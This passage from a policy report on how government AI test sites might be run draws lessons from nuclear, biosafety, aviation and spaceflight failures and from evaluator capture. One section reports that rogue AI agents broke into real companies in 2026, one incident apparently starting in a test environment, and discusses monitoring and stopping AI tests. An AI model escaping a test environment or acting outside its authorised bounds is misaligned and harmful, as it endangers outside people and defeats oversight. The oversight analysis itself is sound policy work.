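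Some of the contaminated air escaped to the surface through an exhaust duct. Twenty-one people tested positive for low levels of internal contamination, and monitors found traces of plutonium and americium off the site, according to the Department of Energy's *Radiological Release Event at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP)* (2015). The board that investigated the accident concluded that the release above ground was preventable.

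Several organisations had a chance to catch the error. Los Alamos National Security was responsible for the drum, and a subcontractor packed it. Nuclear Waste Partnership ran WIPP and also certified waste containers for the government at the sites that produced them. Different parts of the Energy Department supervised the two operators. The department had agreed with New Mexico to remove a large amount of waste from Los Alamos by June 2014, which put pressure on everyone to keep shipping drums.

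That kind of pressure continued after the accident. GAO's *Nuclear Waste* (2016) found that the department's schedule for reopening WIPP had less than a 1% chance of being met, because it left no time for delays. The department's own assessors found that the deadline had contributed to poor safety practices during the recovery. WIPP resumed limited work in 2017, almost three years after the accident.

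The department first expected to spend $242 million on restarting limited operations, but delays added about $64 million, raising the total to roughly $306 million. A new ventilation system was expected to cost another $77 million to $309 million. The department also reached a $74 million settlement with New Mexico, Breaking Energy reported. A Los Angeles Times analysis, reprinted in The Daily World as *2014 nuclear accident in N.M. ranks among costliest in U.S. history*, put the possible long-term cost at more than $2 billion.

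This time the operator lost most of its fee. Los Alamos National Security received $6.25 million of a possible $63.4 million for 2014, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Los Alamos lab contractor loses $57 million over nuclear waste accident* (2015). NNSA also shortened the company's potential time at Los Alamos by two years. WIPP's operator lost about $7.6 million, or 93% of its available fee. Together the two companies lost roughly a fifth of what it cost to restart limited operations, and not all of that loss was for the accident. The cuts came after the damage, but they show that a sponsor can withhold almost a whole year's fee.

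### Failures at laboratories run by civil servants

On 3 February 2021, operators at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, were restarting the institute's research reactor in Maryland after refuelling. They had not locked one fuel element into place. It shifted and blocked its coolant flow, and some of the fuel overheated and melted. The reactor shut down automatically when instruments detected radiation. The estimated dose to the public was far below the legal limit, but the reactor stayed closed for about two years.

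Federal employees run this reactor, and no contractor's fee or split contract was involved, but the causes resembled those at Los Alamos. In its own investigation, NIST blamed inadequate training, procedures that left out steps needed to check the locking, and managers who did not enforce the procedures or supervise refuelling properly. Staff also lacked adequate tools to confirm that an element was secure.

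The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, had a comparable failure in June 2014. Staff at one of its laboratories in Atlanta treated anthrax bacteria with acid and checked a sample for growth after 24 hours. They saw none and sent material to other laboratories that were not equipped for live anthrax. The test plates happened to stay in the incubator, and eight days after the work began, a scientist saw bacteria growing on one of them.

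Dozens of employees may have been exposed, but none fell ill. CDC reported the following month that the main cause was the lack of an approved, written study plan. The scientists had also used a dangerous strain when a harmless one would have worked. CDC closed the laboratory and halted transfers from its high-containment laboratories. It had been warned of the problem in 2006, when the same laboratory sent out live anthrax that it believed was dead. In 2015 the Defense Department found that Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site run by government staff, had unknowingly been sending out live anthrax for more than a decade.

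These cases make it hard to argue that putting civil servants in charge would prevent accidents. But when an agency's own employees make the mistake, the agency can't claim that a contract stopped it from intervening.

### Why nobody has a fair accident rate

Failure rates for contractor-run and government-run laboratories would be better evidence than a handful of famous cases. A fair comparison would require similar laboratories doing similar work under both arrangements, and few exist. Contractors run the American nuclear weapons laboratories and plants, while the civil servants at the National Energy Technology Laboratory work mainly on fossil fuels. A higher accident rate at the weapons sites might be due to the danger of handling plutonium rather than to contractor management.

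Incident counts are also unreliable. Los Alamos recorded 98 reportable safety, security and environmental events in the year before the 2004 shutdown, up from 81 in fiscal 2002. They ranged from an airborne release of radiation to a spill of raw sewage. Other agencies use different definitions and thresholds. A site with more inspectors, or staff more willing to report mistakes, will also seem more dangerous than one that overlooks them. Ratings can be unreliable too, since Y-12's were excellent until the night of the break-in.

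Costs are no easier to compare, as the two estimates for 2004 show. The cases do support the narrower conclusion that both kinds of laboratory tolerated known weaknesses for years, and that it was often people outside the team doing the work who recognised how serious those weaknesses were.

### Outside checks

Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988 to oversee safety at the Energy Department's weapons sites, most of which aren't licensed by any outside body. The board has its own technical staff, some of them stationed at the sites. It can investigate, demand reports and make public recommendations, which the energy secretary must answer but can reject. It can't fine anyone or close a facility, so its influence comes from its expertise and from publicity. In 2007, for example, questions from its staff led Los Alamos to discover that the amount of nuclear material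 it allowed in some vault rooms could have caused a chain reaction.

The Energy Department's Office of Enforcement investigates contractors that may have broken rules on nuclear safety, worker safety or classified information, but in several of these cases the department imposed no fine. In the WIPP case, the department proposed no fines for either operator because both had already lost so much in fees. NNSA gave a similar reason for not fining Los Alamos National Security over criticality violations, according to Exchange Monitor, even though investigators had found that senior managers had not responded effectively. In a 2016 notice about electrical safety, NNSA wrote that four violations repeated earlier ones and would have justified a tougher penalty "if NNSA imposed civil penalties". Until 2005, the law also exempted certain nonprofit operators, including the University of California,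 from paying these fines.

A fee cut may hurt a company more than a fine would. But the sponsor decides on the cut, and it may have reasons to play down a failure it should have prevented. Fines have no real equivalent at a government-run laboratory, because fining it would mostly move public money from one account to another.

| Outside body | Whom it checks | Strongest power |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | The Energy Department's weapons sites, on safety only | Public recommendations that the secretary must answer |
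| Office of Enforcement | Energy Department contractors | Investigations that can lead to fines |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Civilian reactors, including NIST's | Refusing permission to operate |
| Agriculture Department inspectors | CDC laboratories that hold dangerous microbes | Suspending permission to hold them |

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had the most power of these bodies. NIST could not restart its reactor until the commission agreed, and had to accept a binding order to improve its training, procedures and safety culture. The Agriculture Department inspects CDC's laboratories because CDC helps to regulate such laboratories elsewhere and should not inspect its own. Neither AISI nor CAISI has a specialist safety regulator with the commission's kind of power over its AI tests. A government could create such a regulator whether civil servants or contractors ran the laboratory,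 and these cases suggest that having one would matter at least as much as who runs the laboratory.

### What could go wrong at an AI test site

An AI test site might hold model weights, which a thief could copy in hours. The missing disks at Los Alamos are a useful precedent, because the laboratory had so much classified removable media that it could not reliably say what existed. It cut its holdings from more than 80,000 pieces in late 2003 to about 20,000 by March 2005, kept in 20 central libraries with daily inventories. An AI site should also keep few copies of any weights and know where each one is. Inventories would not be enough, though, because a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place. The site would also have to limit and monitor the data leaving its network, and the contract would need to make one organisation responsible for both the monitoring equipment and the people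 who respond to its alarms.

Test material can also leak. Federal inspectors arrived to examine the guards a month after the Y-12 break-in, and one of them found a copy of a written test in a guard official's patrol vehicle the day before guards were due to take it. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) reported the discovery and confirmed that the leak included the answers. The inspectors suspended the testing and rewrote the test. In 2004 the inspector general had reported an earlier leak, in which two guards saw computer simulations of an exercise before taking part in it.

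A leaked AI evaluation would be harder to detect and replace. If the questions or solutions reached a developer's training data, the next model could score well without the ability the test was meant to measure. Writing new questions for a knowledge test might take days, but replacing Zero Energy would take months. The site would therefore need spare tests that only a small group had seen, and a record of who had handled each one.

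The third hazard is a model that acts outside the test. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House completed its voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities in August 2026, weeks after rogue agents had broken into real companies. At least one incident that summer, AISI's in July, began in a test environment. As with the drum from Los Alamos, a mistake at one site put people elsewhere at risk, though they had no say in how the site was run.

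An AI site needs live monitoring, which AISI's evaluation lacked. The monitors need the authority to stop a test, and they must not depend on its being finished. They will sometimes have to stop one, so the government also has to plan for closures. The plutonium facility and WIPP were each the only American site that could do their work, and when they closed, most of that work stopped for years. AISI lost only a few months, but frontier developers can release several models in that time. A second secure site would be expensive, but without one a government might have to choose between resuming dangerous tests too early and letting new models go untested.

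## How evaluators come to favour the companies they check

Outside inspectors caught several of the failures at the nuclear sites, but an inspector who finds a problem must also be willing to report it. Capture happens when a body meant to check an interest comes to serve it. This can happen without bribery, because evaluators may depend on someone who would prefer a mild result, or come to share a company's view of which risks are acceptable. Capture of this kind is hard to prove because a lenient finding can look just like an honest mistake.

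### An operator that protects its contract

Lockheed Martin ran Sandia through a subsidiary, Sandia Corporation, under a contract worth about $2.4 billion a year that was due to expire in September 2012. In *Alleged Attempts by Sandia National Laboratories to Influence Congress and Federal Officials*, the Energy Department's inspector general (2014) described how laboratory officials tried to keep the contract without competing for it.

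In 2009, a strategy team began working to extend Lockheed's contract to run Sandia. A presentation that March proposed a seven-year extension, with the possibility of 12 more years. If that failed, the team would help Lockheed win a competition for the contract, partly by trying to influence the criteria for judging bids. One of the team's three consultants advised Lockheed to lobby Congress aggressively but keep a low profile. The team listed the people who would make the decision and those who could influence them. Senior officials from Sandia and Lockheed then met the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, and a Sandia official met a member of New Mexico's congressional delegation.

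As far as the inspector general could tell, the government paid for all this through the contract. Federal law bars contractors from using public money to lobby for a contract extension. Sandia replied that it was only showing how well it met the department's needs, and that officials needed the information to decide. A sponsor does need to hear from its operator before deciding on an extension, but here the government was paying its own laboratory for advice on whether the laboratory's parent company should face competition.

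In August 2015 Sandia Corporation agreed to pay $4,790,042 to settle the allegations, without admitting liability (Justice Department, *Sandia Corporation Agrees to Pay $4.7 Million to Resolve Allegations*, 2015). That was about 0.2% of one year's contract value. The Center for Public Integrity (2015) reported that the company could not pay directly from its contract revenue and planned to use its award fees. The government paid those fees too, but the company could otherwise have kept them as profit.

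The safeguard here, a conflict rule, let the government recover some money but did little to prevent the lobbying. Sandia's own lawyer had warned in 2004 against helping Lockheed compete at the contract's expense. In a 2010 email, a Sandia official wrote that the laboratory had used operating money in the same way to secure extensions in 1998 and 2003. The scheme came to light only after a 2013 review of consultants' contracts at several laboratories. POGO (2014) noted that the review found a former member of Congress had received more than $450,000 with little or no documentation of the work. Lockheed got several short extensions without competition before NNSA put the contract up for competition and Honeywell took over in 2017.

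### A company that employs its own checkers

Every new American airliner needs a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which doesn't have enough engineers to check every part itself. The law lets it delegate the work, as it has for more than 50 years. Under the older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers, many of them employees of manufacturers, who dealt regularly with an FAA contact. In 2005 it created the Organization Designation Authorization programme, under which it authorises the company instead. At the time of the 737 MAX, Boeing selected, paid and supervised about 1,500 employees who acted for the FAA.

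The FAA first decides which certification tasks to keep. It is meant to delegate familiar or low-risk designs and keep those that are new or critical to safety. Boeing analyses and tests the aircraft to show that it meets the rules. For delegated tasks, Boeing's representatives then decide on the FAA's behalf whether it does. The FAA reviews their work, concentrating on the greatest risks, and issues the certificate.

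The FAA delegated more of the 737 MAX certification work to Boeing as the project went on. It had delegated 28 of 87 tasks in 2013 and 79 of 91 by November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 staff, but only 24 were engineers, six of them senior. That was one engineer for roughly every 60 Boeing representatives.

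The delegated work included safety documents for the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), new software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and false readings triggered it before both 737 MAX crashes. The crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people in total.

Boeing's representatives had information that could have alerted the FAA. In 2013 one of them approved a plan to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. Boeing feared that calling it new might mean "a greater certification and training impact". Several representatives also knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. They did not tell the FAA, and no rule specifically required them to. In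 a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded reported feeling undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

The House committee blamed "regulatory capture" at the FAA. Its Democratic staff wrote the report, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Some of the committee's evidence points to poor communication rather than favouritism. When Boeing made MCAS more powerful in 2016, it did not tell the FAA's oversight office, and neither did the FAA test pilots in another office who knew about the change.

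In 2021 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. The fault lay at least partly in that process, which did not ensure that Boeing's representatives were independent enough. *FAA again under fire over MAX certification process* (Dowling, 2021) reports that some engineers had worked on a design for Boeing and then approved it for the FAA. The FAA also did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

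The FAA's own employees were also susceptible to pressure from Boeing. The House committee found that senior FAA managers had sided with Boeing against the agency's technical experts over rudder cables on the 737 MAX and lightning protection on the 787. When the FAA surveyed its safety staff, 56% of respondents in the certification service thought that outside pressure interfered with safety decisions, although only a quarter of the staff surveyed replied. The Senate Commerce Committee later reported that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reaction times, which the agency ran while deciding whether the 737 MAX could fly again.

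### The case for delegation

A manufacturer's engineers know its aircraft better than any visiting inspector could, and aviation authorities around the world rely on them. In 2018 four US manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft. The FAA would have needed many more engineers to do this work itself, and would have had to recruit many of them from the same companies.

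The safety record was also excellent. Deaths per 100 million passengers on US commercial flights fell by 95% in the two decades before the first 737 MAX crash. US airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, a period with more than ten million American commercial flights a year. This is good evidence that widespread delegation can coexist with very safe flying, but weaker evidence that delegation caused the safety. Pilots, maintenance and air traffic control also matter, and the newer form of delegation had been fully in place only since 2009.

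Unions representing FAA staff had warned of the danger in February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the 737 MAX. They argued that a company with a large financial incentive would not always judge its own compliance correctly, and that later audits were unlikely to catch its mistakes. They accepted some delegation but wanted FAA engineers involved early, at the riskiest points.

### What the 2020 law changed

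Congress changed the rules in December 2020. Since January 2022, according to the U.S. Code, the FAA has had to approve each new representative an aircraft designer selects, and it cannot hand that decision back to the company. It has 30 days to decide and can later withdraw its approval for any reason it considers appropriate. The law also required a review of the qualifications of existing representatives at makers of large aircraft.

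The law also made it illegal for supervisors at these manufacturers to interfere with the representatives' work, and individual supervisors can be fined. Interference includes threats and harassment, but also giving representatives other duties that conflict with their FAA work, according to the text on FindLaw. Boeing still pays its representatives, and they must report interference to an office inside the company, which investigates and then reports to the FAA.

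The evidence that these changes work is mixed. Before the law, the FAA proposed fines of $1.25 million over cases that included at least four managers pressuring or interfering with representatives at Boeing's South Carolina factory, according to Insurance Journal's *Boeing Facing $1.25M Fine by FAA for Undue Pressure* (2020). After the law took effect, the FAA found that a Boeing employee had pressed a representative to sign off a 737 MAX to meet a delivery schedule, although the representative had judged that it did not meet the standards. The FAA proposed $3.1 million in fines for this and other violations between September 2023 and February 2024. The pressure therefore continued, but in this case the representative recognised the fault and the FAA learned of the pressure. These few cases don't show whether interference has become rarer.

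The FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) records that a legally required expert panel made 53 recommendations, 44 of them to Boeing alone, and that the FAA agreed with all of them. A month later, in *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), the Transportation Department's inspector general judged the FAA's own processes for finding and resolving those issues ineffective.

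The FAA has since come closer to testing delegation. It had taken over the final safety checks on each new 737 MAX in 2019 and each new 787 in 2022. From September 2025 Boeing and the FAA did these checks in alternate weeks, and their findings were similar, according to *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026). In July 2026 the FAA decided to return the checks to Boeing. The comparison is encouraging but limited, because the two sides checked different aircraft and Boeing had good reason to be careful while the FAA was comparing results. The checks also covered finished aircraft, whereas the problem with MCAS was in the design.

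### Evaluators who need access, jobs or fees

An evaluator can work for a separate organisation and still need something from the company. Stock analysts, for example, used to rely on private conversations with company managers. The accounting researchers Shuping Chen and Dawn Matsumoto found in 2006 that analysts who gave a company favourable recommendations went on to forecast its earnings more accurately relative to their rivals, which suggests that managers rewarded them with information. Chen and Matsumoto did not find this advantage after October 2000, when a US rule stopped companies from giving important information only to selected analysts, so the rule seems to have removed the reward.

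The prospect of a job can have a similar effect. In a 2018 study of US patent examiners, the economists Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. The examiners were also more lenient towards other likely employers, and the resulting patents were of lower quality. In a 2016 study, Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia found that credit analysts inflated their ratings of future employers before changing jobs, but not their ratings of other companies.

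Other research finds benefits from the revolving door, the movement of staff between regulators and industry. In a 2015 study, Ed deHaan and colleagues traced the careers of 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator. They found that enforcement was tougher in cases handled by lawyers who later joined firms that defended clients against the commission, perhaps because tough work showed off their skill. However, they found some signs of leniency among those based in Washington. Elisabeth Kempf found in 2020 that the prospect of a job at an investment bank could encourage credit analysts to rate more accurately.

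These findings are compatible. Evaluators who hope to be hired for their expertise have a reason to do good work, but also a reason to go easy on a company they might join while they are assessing it. This makes a stronger case for removing evaluators from cases that involve a prospective employer than for banning them from ever joining the industry.

Governments also use cooling-off periods, which restrict what officials can do for a time after they leave. In the United States, an airline can hire a former FAA inspector who oversaw it, but it cannot use the inspector to represent it before the agency for the first two years after the inspector leaves. There is little direct evidence that such periods make evaluators stricter, and long ones could discourage good candidates from joining a regulator.

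The evidence for ending companies' control over evaluators' pay is much stronger. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator on a two-year experiment involving 473 factories, reported in 2013. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent staff repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year accurate auditors earned more. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the pollution standard, and the factories they audited cut their emissions. Because the regulator made several changes together, the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from payment alone.

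Publication also lets outsiders compare evaluators. Cornaggia and her colleagues could detect inflated ratings because other agencies had published ratings of the same companies. The bias would have been much harder to see if only one agency had rated the companies, or if the agencies had kept their ratings secret.

### Where AI testing is exposed

A contractor running a government AI laboratory would have the same reason as Sandia to lobby for its contract, and might also need to please developers. If the sponsor's yearly plan rewarded the contractor for the number of models it tested before release, a developer could lower the contractor's score by withholding a model. The sponsor could instead reward the quality of the tests, set the date of the next competition for the contract in advance, and audit the contractor's contacts with officials and developers. Partnerships between a laboratory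 and the developers it tests would create a further conflict of interest.

If a government accepted developers' own test results as official findings, it would be delegating much as the FAA did, but with far fewer years of experience to justify it. Delegation could still make sense for routine tests with settled methods. Government staff would keep the tests of new or dangerous capabilities, and would need to resist handing them over as a release date approached. Developers' testers should also have a duty to report alarming results directly to the government, even if no test plan requires them, because a narrower duty can miss results like the ten-second one in the simulator.

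A government could check delegated results more effectively than by alternating weeks. Its testers could rerun a random selection of a developer's evaluations without announcing which ones. Two teams can test identical copies of a model at the same time, whereas aircraft inspectors would have to spend time examining a finished plane twice. Differences between the results would not prove bias, since elicitation can change a score, but a developer whose own results repeatedly looked safer would have to explain why.

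AISI's testers are civil servants, but they could still lose early access to a developer's next model after a harsh report, even if nobody threatens this. A legal right to test before release would remove most of that pressure. A weaker rule could require any developer that gives one outside evaluator early access to offer the same access to the government, much as the American disclosure rule did for stock analysts.

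Job moves are harder to regulate because government testers and AI companies hire from the same small group of experts. AISI recruited its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, from Google DeepMind, and a ban on such moves would have deprived it of useful knowledge. A year's cooling-off period is also long in a field where tests can become obsolete within months. A more practical rule would require testers to disclose job talks with a company and stop evaluating its models, although a small team might then have nobody left with the right skills.

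Fees are a problem mainly for private evaluators, especially auditors whom developers choose and pay. A government could collect the money from developers and assign the auditors itself, as in Gujarat. Publishing results would help under every arrangement, but some AI test results contain information that could help an attacker. In those cases, a second team with the necessary clearances could review the full results, and the government could publish whether the two teams agreed. Evaluators would need separate protection from political pressure, which has already reached CAISI.

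## Keeping enough expertise in government to oversee a contractor

Most safeguards against capture, such as rerunning a sample of a developer's tests, depend on someone in government who can tell good technical work from bad. British nuclear regulators use the term "intelligent customer" for an organisation that keeps enough skill to specify, judge and challenge a contractor's work.

The idea gained influence after safety regulators audited Dounreay, a nuclear site in northern Scotland, in 1998. They found that the UK Atomic Energy Authority, which ran the site, had let its own technical staff shrink and relied too heavily on contractors. Since April 2000, a condition in British nuclear site licences has required operators to assess how a reorganisation or staff cut might affect safety before they make it.

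The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) now inspects operators for this ability. ONR's *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024) defines an intelligent customer as an organisation that can recognise when it needs work done, specify the work, set standards for it, supervise it and judge the result. For example, an operator might pay contractors to write a safety case, the documented argument that a plant is safe to run. The operator must then be able to check the contractors' qualifications, methods and data, challenge their conclusions and take the lead in presenting the safety case to the regulator. It doesn't need to be able to do the detailed analysis itself.

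By this standard, an official overseeing an AI laboratory would need to understand a test well enough to ask how an agent got past a router, but would not need to know how to build a simulated company network.

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) considers direct employment generally the most secure way for a nuclear operator to keep core skills in house. It accepts secondees and some long-term contractors who work under the operator's own rules, but the operator must show that they can't all leave without being replaced. It also expects contingency plans for skills that only one person has. ONR can hold a nuclear operator to these standards, but a government department that hires a contractor to run a laboratory usually has no regulator checking that it remains a competent buyer.

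### Columbia: fewer overseers and more dependence

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its seven astronauts. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and damaged the left wing.

NASA had spent the previous decade handing shuttle work to companies. In 1996 it signed a contract with United Space Alliance, a joint venture between Lockheed Martin and Rockwell (Boeing later took over Rockwell's share). The arrangement resembled a GOCO laboratory. NASA still owned the shuttles and decided when to launch, while the company prepared them for flight and took over many inspections that NASA employees had done.

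Between 1993 and 2002, the number of civil servants working on the shuttle fell by 55%, while the number of contractor staff fell by 40%. At NASA headquarters, the number of shuttle civil servants fell from 120 to 12. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) concluded that these cuts had reduced NASA's oversight of contractors just as it came to depend more on their engineering judgment. José Garcia, a senior engineer at Kennedy Space Center, had written to President Clinton in 1995 to warn that NASA was about to remove the shuttle's most important safeguard, which was having a government team and a contractor team check each other's engineering.

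After the foam strike on Columbia, Boeing engineers estimated the damage with a computer model called Crater. The foam was about 400 times larger than the objects Crater was designed to handle. Boeing had recently moved this work from California to Houston, and few of its experienced engineers were willing to move. Columbia's last flight was the first on which the Houston team worked without guidance from the experienced engineers in California. The shuttle programme had predicted in October 2002 that the move would increase risk, yet nobody at NASA asked the California engineers to check the result. NASA's safety staff could not do detailed analysis of their own, so in meetings they usually faced people who knew more than they did.

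Lost expertise explains only part of the accident. Some NASA engineers worried about the foam, and the team assessing the damage asked for images of the wing, but managers refused to obtain them. NASA still employed people who suspected the danger, but they lacked the authority to make managers investigate it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent engineering authority, with its own funding, that would own the shuttle's technical requirements and have sole power to waive them.

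The board also found that outside experts could do this kind of checking well. The Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit research centre with about 2,200 technical staff, reviews Air Force rockets and tells the service whether each is ready for launch. The board reported failure rates of 2.9% for these launches and 14.6% for commercial ones. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so the reviews may not explain the whole gap. Still, a government can get independent technical advice from people who are not civil servants, provided they don't work for the contractor under review.

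### Nimrod: a customer that did not read the reports

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Nimrods had been in service for more than 30 years, and the Ministry of Defence had recently completed a safety case for the fleet that should have identified the risk of such a fire. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared the safety case with the ministry's project team, and the technology company QinetiQ had been the independent adviser.

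Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the project team had failed to act as an intelligent customer at any stage. The team had given the work to a relatively junior person without proper supervision and had not read BAE's reports carefully. BAE had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". QinetiQ had supported approval of the reports without reading them. Hiring QinetiQ to check BAE's work gave no protection because the ministry did not notice that neither company had done its job.

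The review's chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)* describes how the ministry lost the ability to notice airworthiness problems. In the 1990s a Chief Engineer was responsible for the airworthiness of every RAF aircraft, and five officers worked full time auditing the teams that managed the aircraft. If a non-engineer held a management post, engineers had to hold the posts above and below it. The ministry later abolished the Chief Engineer's post, stopped full airworthiness audits and moved more work to industry. Haddon-Cave listed the "dilution of aircraft engineering skills" among the changes that weakened safety. The ministry's logistics organisation had reported in 2002 that its pool of suitably qualified and experienced people was shrinking.

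That organisation was also under orders to cut its costs by 20% in about five years. It planned to become an "intelligent Decider" instead of a provider and to cut its workforce by 20–40%. Haddon-Cave blamed these savings targets and constant reorganisation at least as much as lost skill, because they took up the time of the people responsible for safety. An intelligent customer needs staff who have the time to read what it has bought as well as the knowledge to understand it.

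### How thin NNSA's oversight is

NNSA has far fewer officials per contractor employee than the shuttle programme had. It had about 1,800 federal employees during the government shutdown of October 2025, when it sent about 1,400 home and kept nearly 400 at work. About 60,000 contractor employees run its laboratories and plants.

| | Government staff | Contractor staff | Contractor staff per official |
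|---|---|---|---|
| Space shuttle programme, 1993 | 3,781 | 26,310 | 7 |
| Space shuttle programme, 2002 | 1,718 | 15,744 | 9 |
| NNSA, October 2025 | about 1,800 | about 60,000 | about 33 |

The comparison is rough because many of NASA's staff did engineering work themselves, while NNSA's staff mainly manage programmes and oversee contractors. The ratio also doesn't measure how skilled the officials are.

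Congress is partly responsible for NNSA's low federal staffing. In 2014 it capped most of the agency's federal workforce at 1,690, and in 2019 it raised the cap to 1,890. NNSA's budget roughly doubled in the decade after 2015. In February 2025 the Energy Department abruptly dismissed some NNSA employees, then tried to bring most of them back within days. The Associated Press reported as many as 350 dismissals, although the department said fewer than 50.

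GAO put the Department of Energy's contract management on its list of high-risk programmes in 1990, and NNSA's was still there in the 2025 update. In 2015 GAO recommended that NNSA find out whether it had enough qualified people to oversee its contractors. In 2023 it reported that NNSA had no complete schedule or cost estimate for resuming production of plutonium weapon cores, a programme likely to cost at least $18 billion. In 2024 it found shortages in critical jobs at the department's nuclear cleanup office, which also works mainly through contractors. A sponsor with these gaps will struggle to tell whether a contractor's plan is realistic.

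### The complaint that there is too much oversight

People who run the laboratories have often made the opposite complaint, and three major reviews largely agreed with them. In 1995 a task force led by Robert Galvin, a former head of Motorola, found that the Energy Department was increasingly dictating how the laboratories worked, when it should have been deciding what they worked on. The task force wanted a nonprofit corporation to take over most of the department's role in governing the laboratories.

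In 2014 a panel led by Norman Augustine, a former head of Lockheed Martin, and Richard Mies, a retired admiral, reported that trust between NNSA and its laboratories had broken down. Officials were checking individual transactions, and too many of them could stop work without being responsible for getting it done. The panel proposed cutting back audits and inspections and replacing yearly performance fees with fixed fees. It also wanted federal staff to have stronger technical and managerial skills.

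The Commission to Review the Effectiveness of the National Energy Laboratories (CRENEL) reached similar conclusions in 2015. It counted more than 50 earlier reports on the laboratories over four decades, many of which had found the same problems. It recommended giving laboratories more freedom in how they worked and holding them accountable for the results.

These reviews conflict less with Columbia and Nimrod than they first appear to. Officials who can't judge whether an experiment is sound can still check whether the laboratory followed a procedure, so an office short of expertise may produce more rules while missing the main danger. Skilled overseers can ask for less paperwork because they know which parts of the work matter. This explanation is plausible, but none of the three reviews tested it by comparing offices with more and less skilled staff.

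The department has tried several times to loosen its control. It cancelled or merged many internal orders after the Galvin report. After CRENEL, it tried removing many requirements from Stanford University's contract to run the SLAC laboratory in California. NNSA published a new description of federal and contractor roles in 2019, and in 2022 it began another effort to cut unnecessary approvals. But outside experts who followed NNSA's reforms for Congress found that the agency lacked good measures of whether the burden on laboratories was falling. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* adds that the department's shift from checking transactions to checking whole systems led to new concerns about micromanagement.

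The Federation's proposal also cites experts who believe that the best sponsors set research objectives and let laboratories choose their methods. This advice is sensible for research but riskier for security and safety. At Y-12, officials who had been told to leave the contractor's methods alone did not make it repair its broken cameras. In AI testing, a sponsor can leave most choices of method to the operator, but it needs to understand the ones that determine a result, such as how long a model had to attempt a task.

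### How the weapons laboratories kept their skills after 1992

The United States carried out its last nuclear test in September 1992. Until then, designers could discover their mistakes by testing a weapon. Afterwards the laboratories had to judge ageing weapons without such tests, while the people who had designed and tested them retired.

Congress and the Energy Department responded with a programme of supercomputer simulations, laboratory experiments and inspections of dismantled weapons. This work kept the designers' skills in use and attracted younger scientists. The laboratories' main method for judging each weapon from the results is to compare the margin, M, by which it exceeds what it needs to work, with the uncertainty in the calculation, U. If M/U is well above 1, designers can be confident in the weapon. If it is close to 1, they need to increase the margin or reduce the uncertainty.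 The ratio is only as reliable as the estimate of U, which depends partly on expert judgement.

For this reason the government kept two laboratories that could design a nuclear warhead, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore. Each is responsible for particular weapons and reviews the other's work, in some cases with its own computer codes. Two teams can share a mistaken assumption, but they are less likely to make the same calculation error. Sandia, which engineers most of the non-nuclear parts, has no equivalent laboratory to review its work.

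President Clinton introduced a yearly assessment of the nuclear stockpile in 1995, and Congress made it law in 2002. The directors of Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia each report on the safety and performance of the weapons their laboratory works on, and on whether the country needs to resume nuclear testing. Each director must have a separate team of experts challenge the findings. The energy and defence secretaries can add comments but must send the reports to the President unchanged, so the President sees each director's own judgement.

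In 2015 a National Academies committee judged peer review between the laboratories healthy but worried about their ability to design weapons. Reviewing an old design does not exercise all the skills needed to create a new one. The committee recommended that the laboratories compete to design and build prototypes, which they could test without a nuclear explosion. An AI testing body could lose its skills in the same way if its staff ran and reviewed existing evaluations but never built new ones.

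Contractors employ almost all of the people with this expertise. Federal officials fund the work and question it, but they rely on one laboratory to check the other's science. This arrangement has given the government credible technical advice for more than 30 years without a large staff of its own weapons designers. However, the two laboratories are not fully independent. They share a sponsor, both benefit when it spends more on weapons, and the University of California is a partner in the companies that run them.

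The arrangement would also be expensive to copy for AI, because each laboratory would need its own secure facilities and enough skill to create its own tests. A government with only one AI laboratory could ask an ally's institute or a private evaluator to repeat its most important tests. The government would still need officials who could understand a disagreement between the two teams.

### Competing with AI companies for staff

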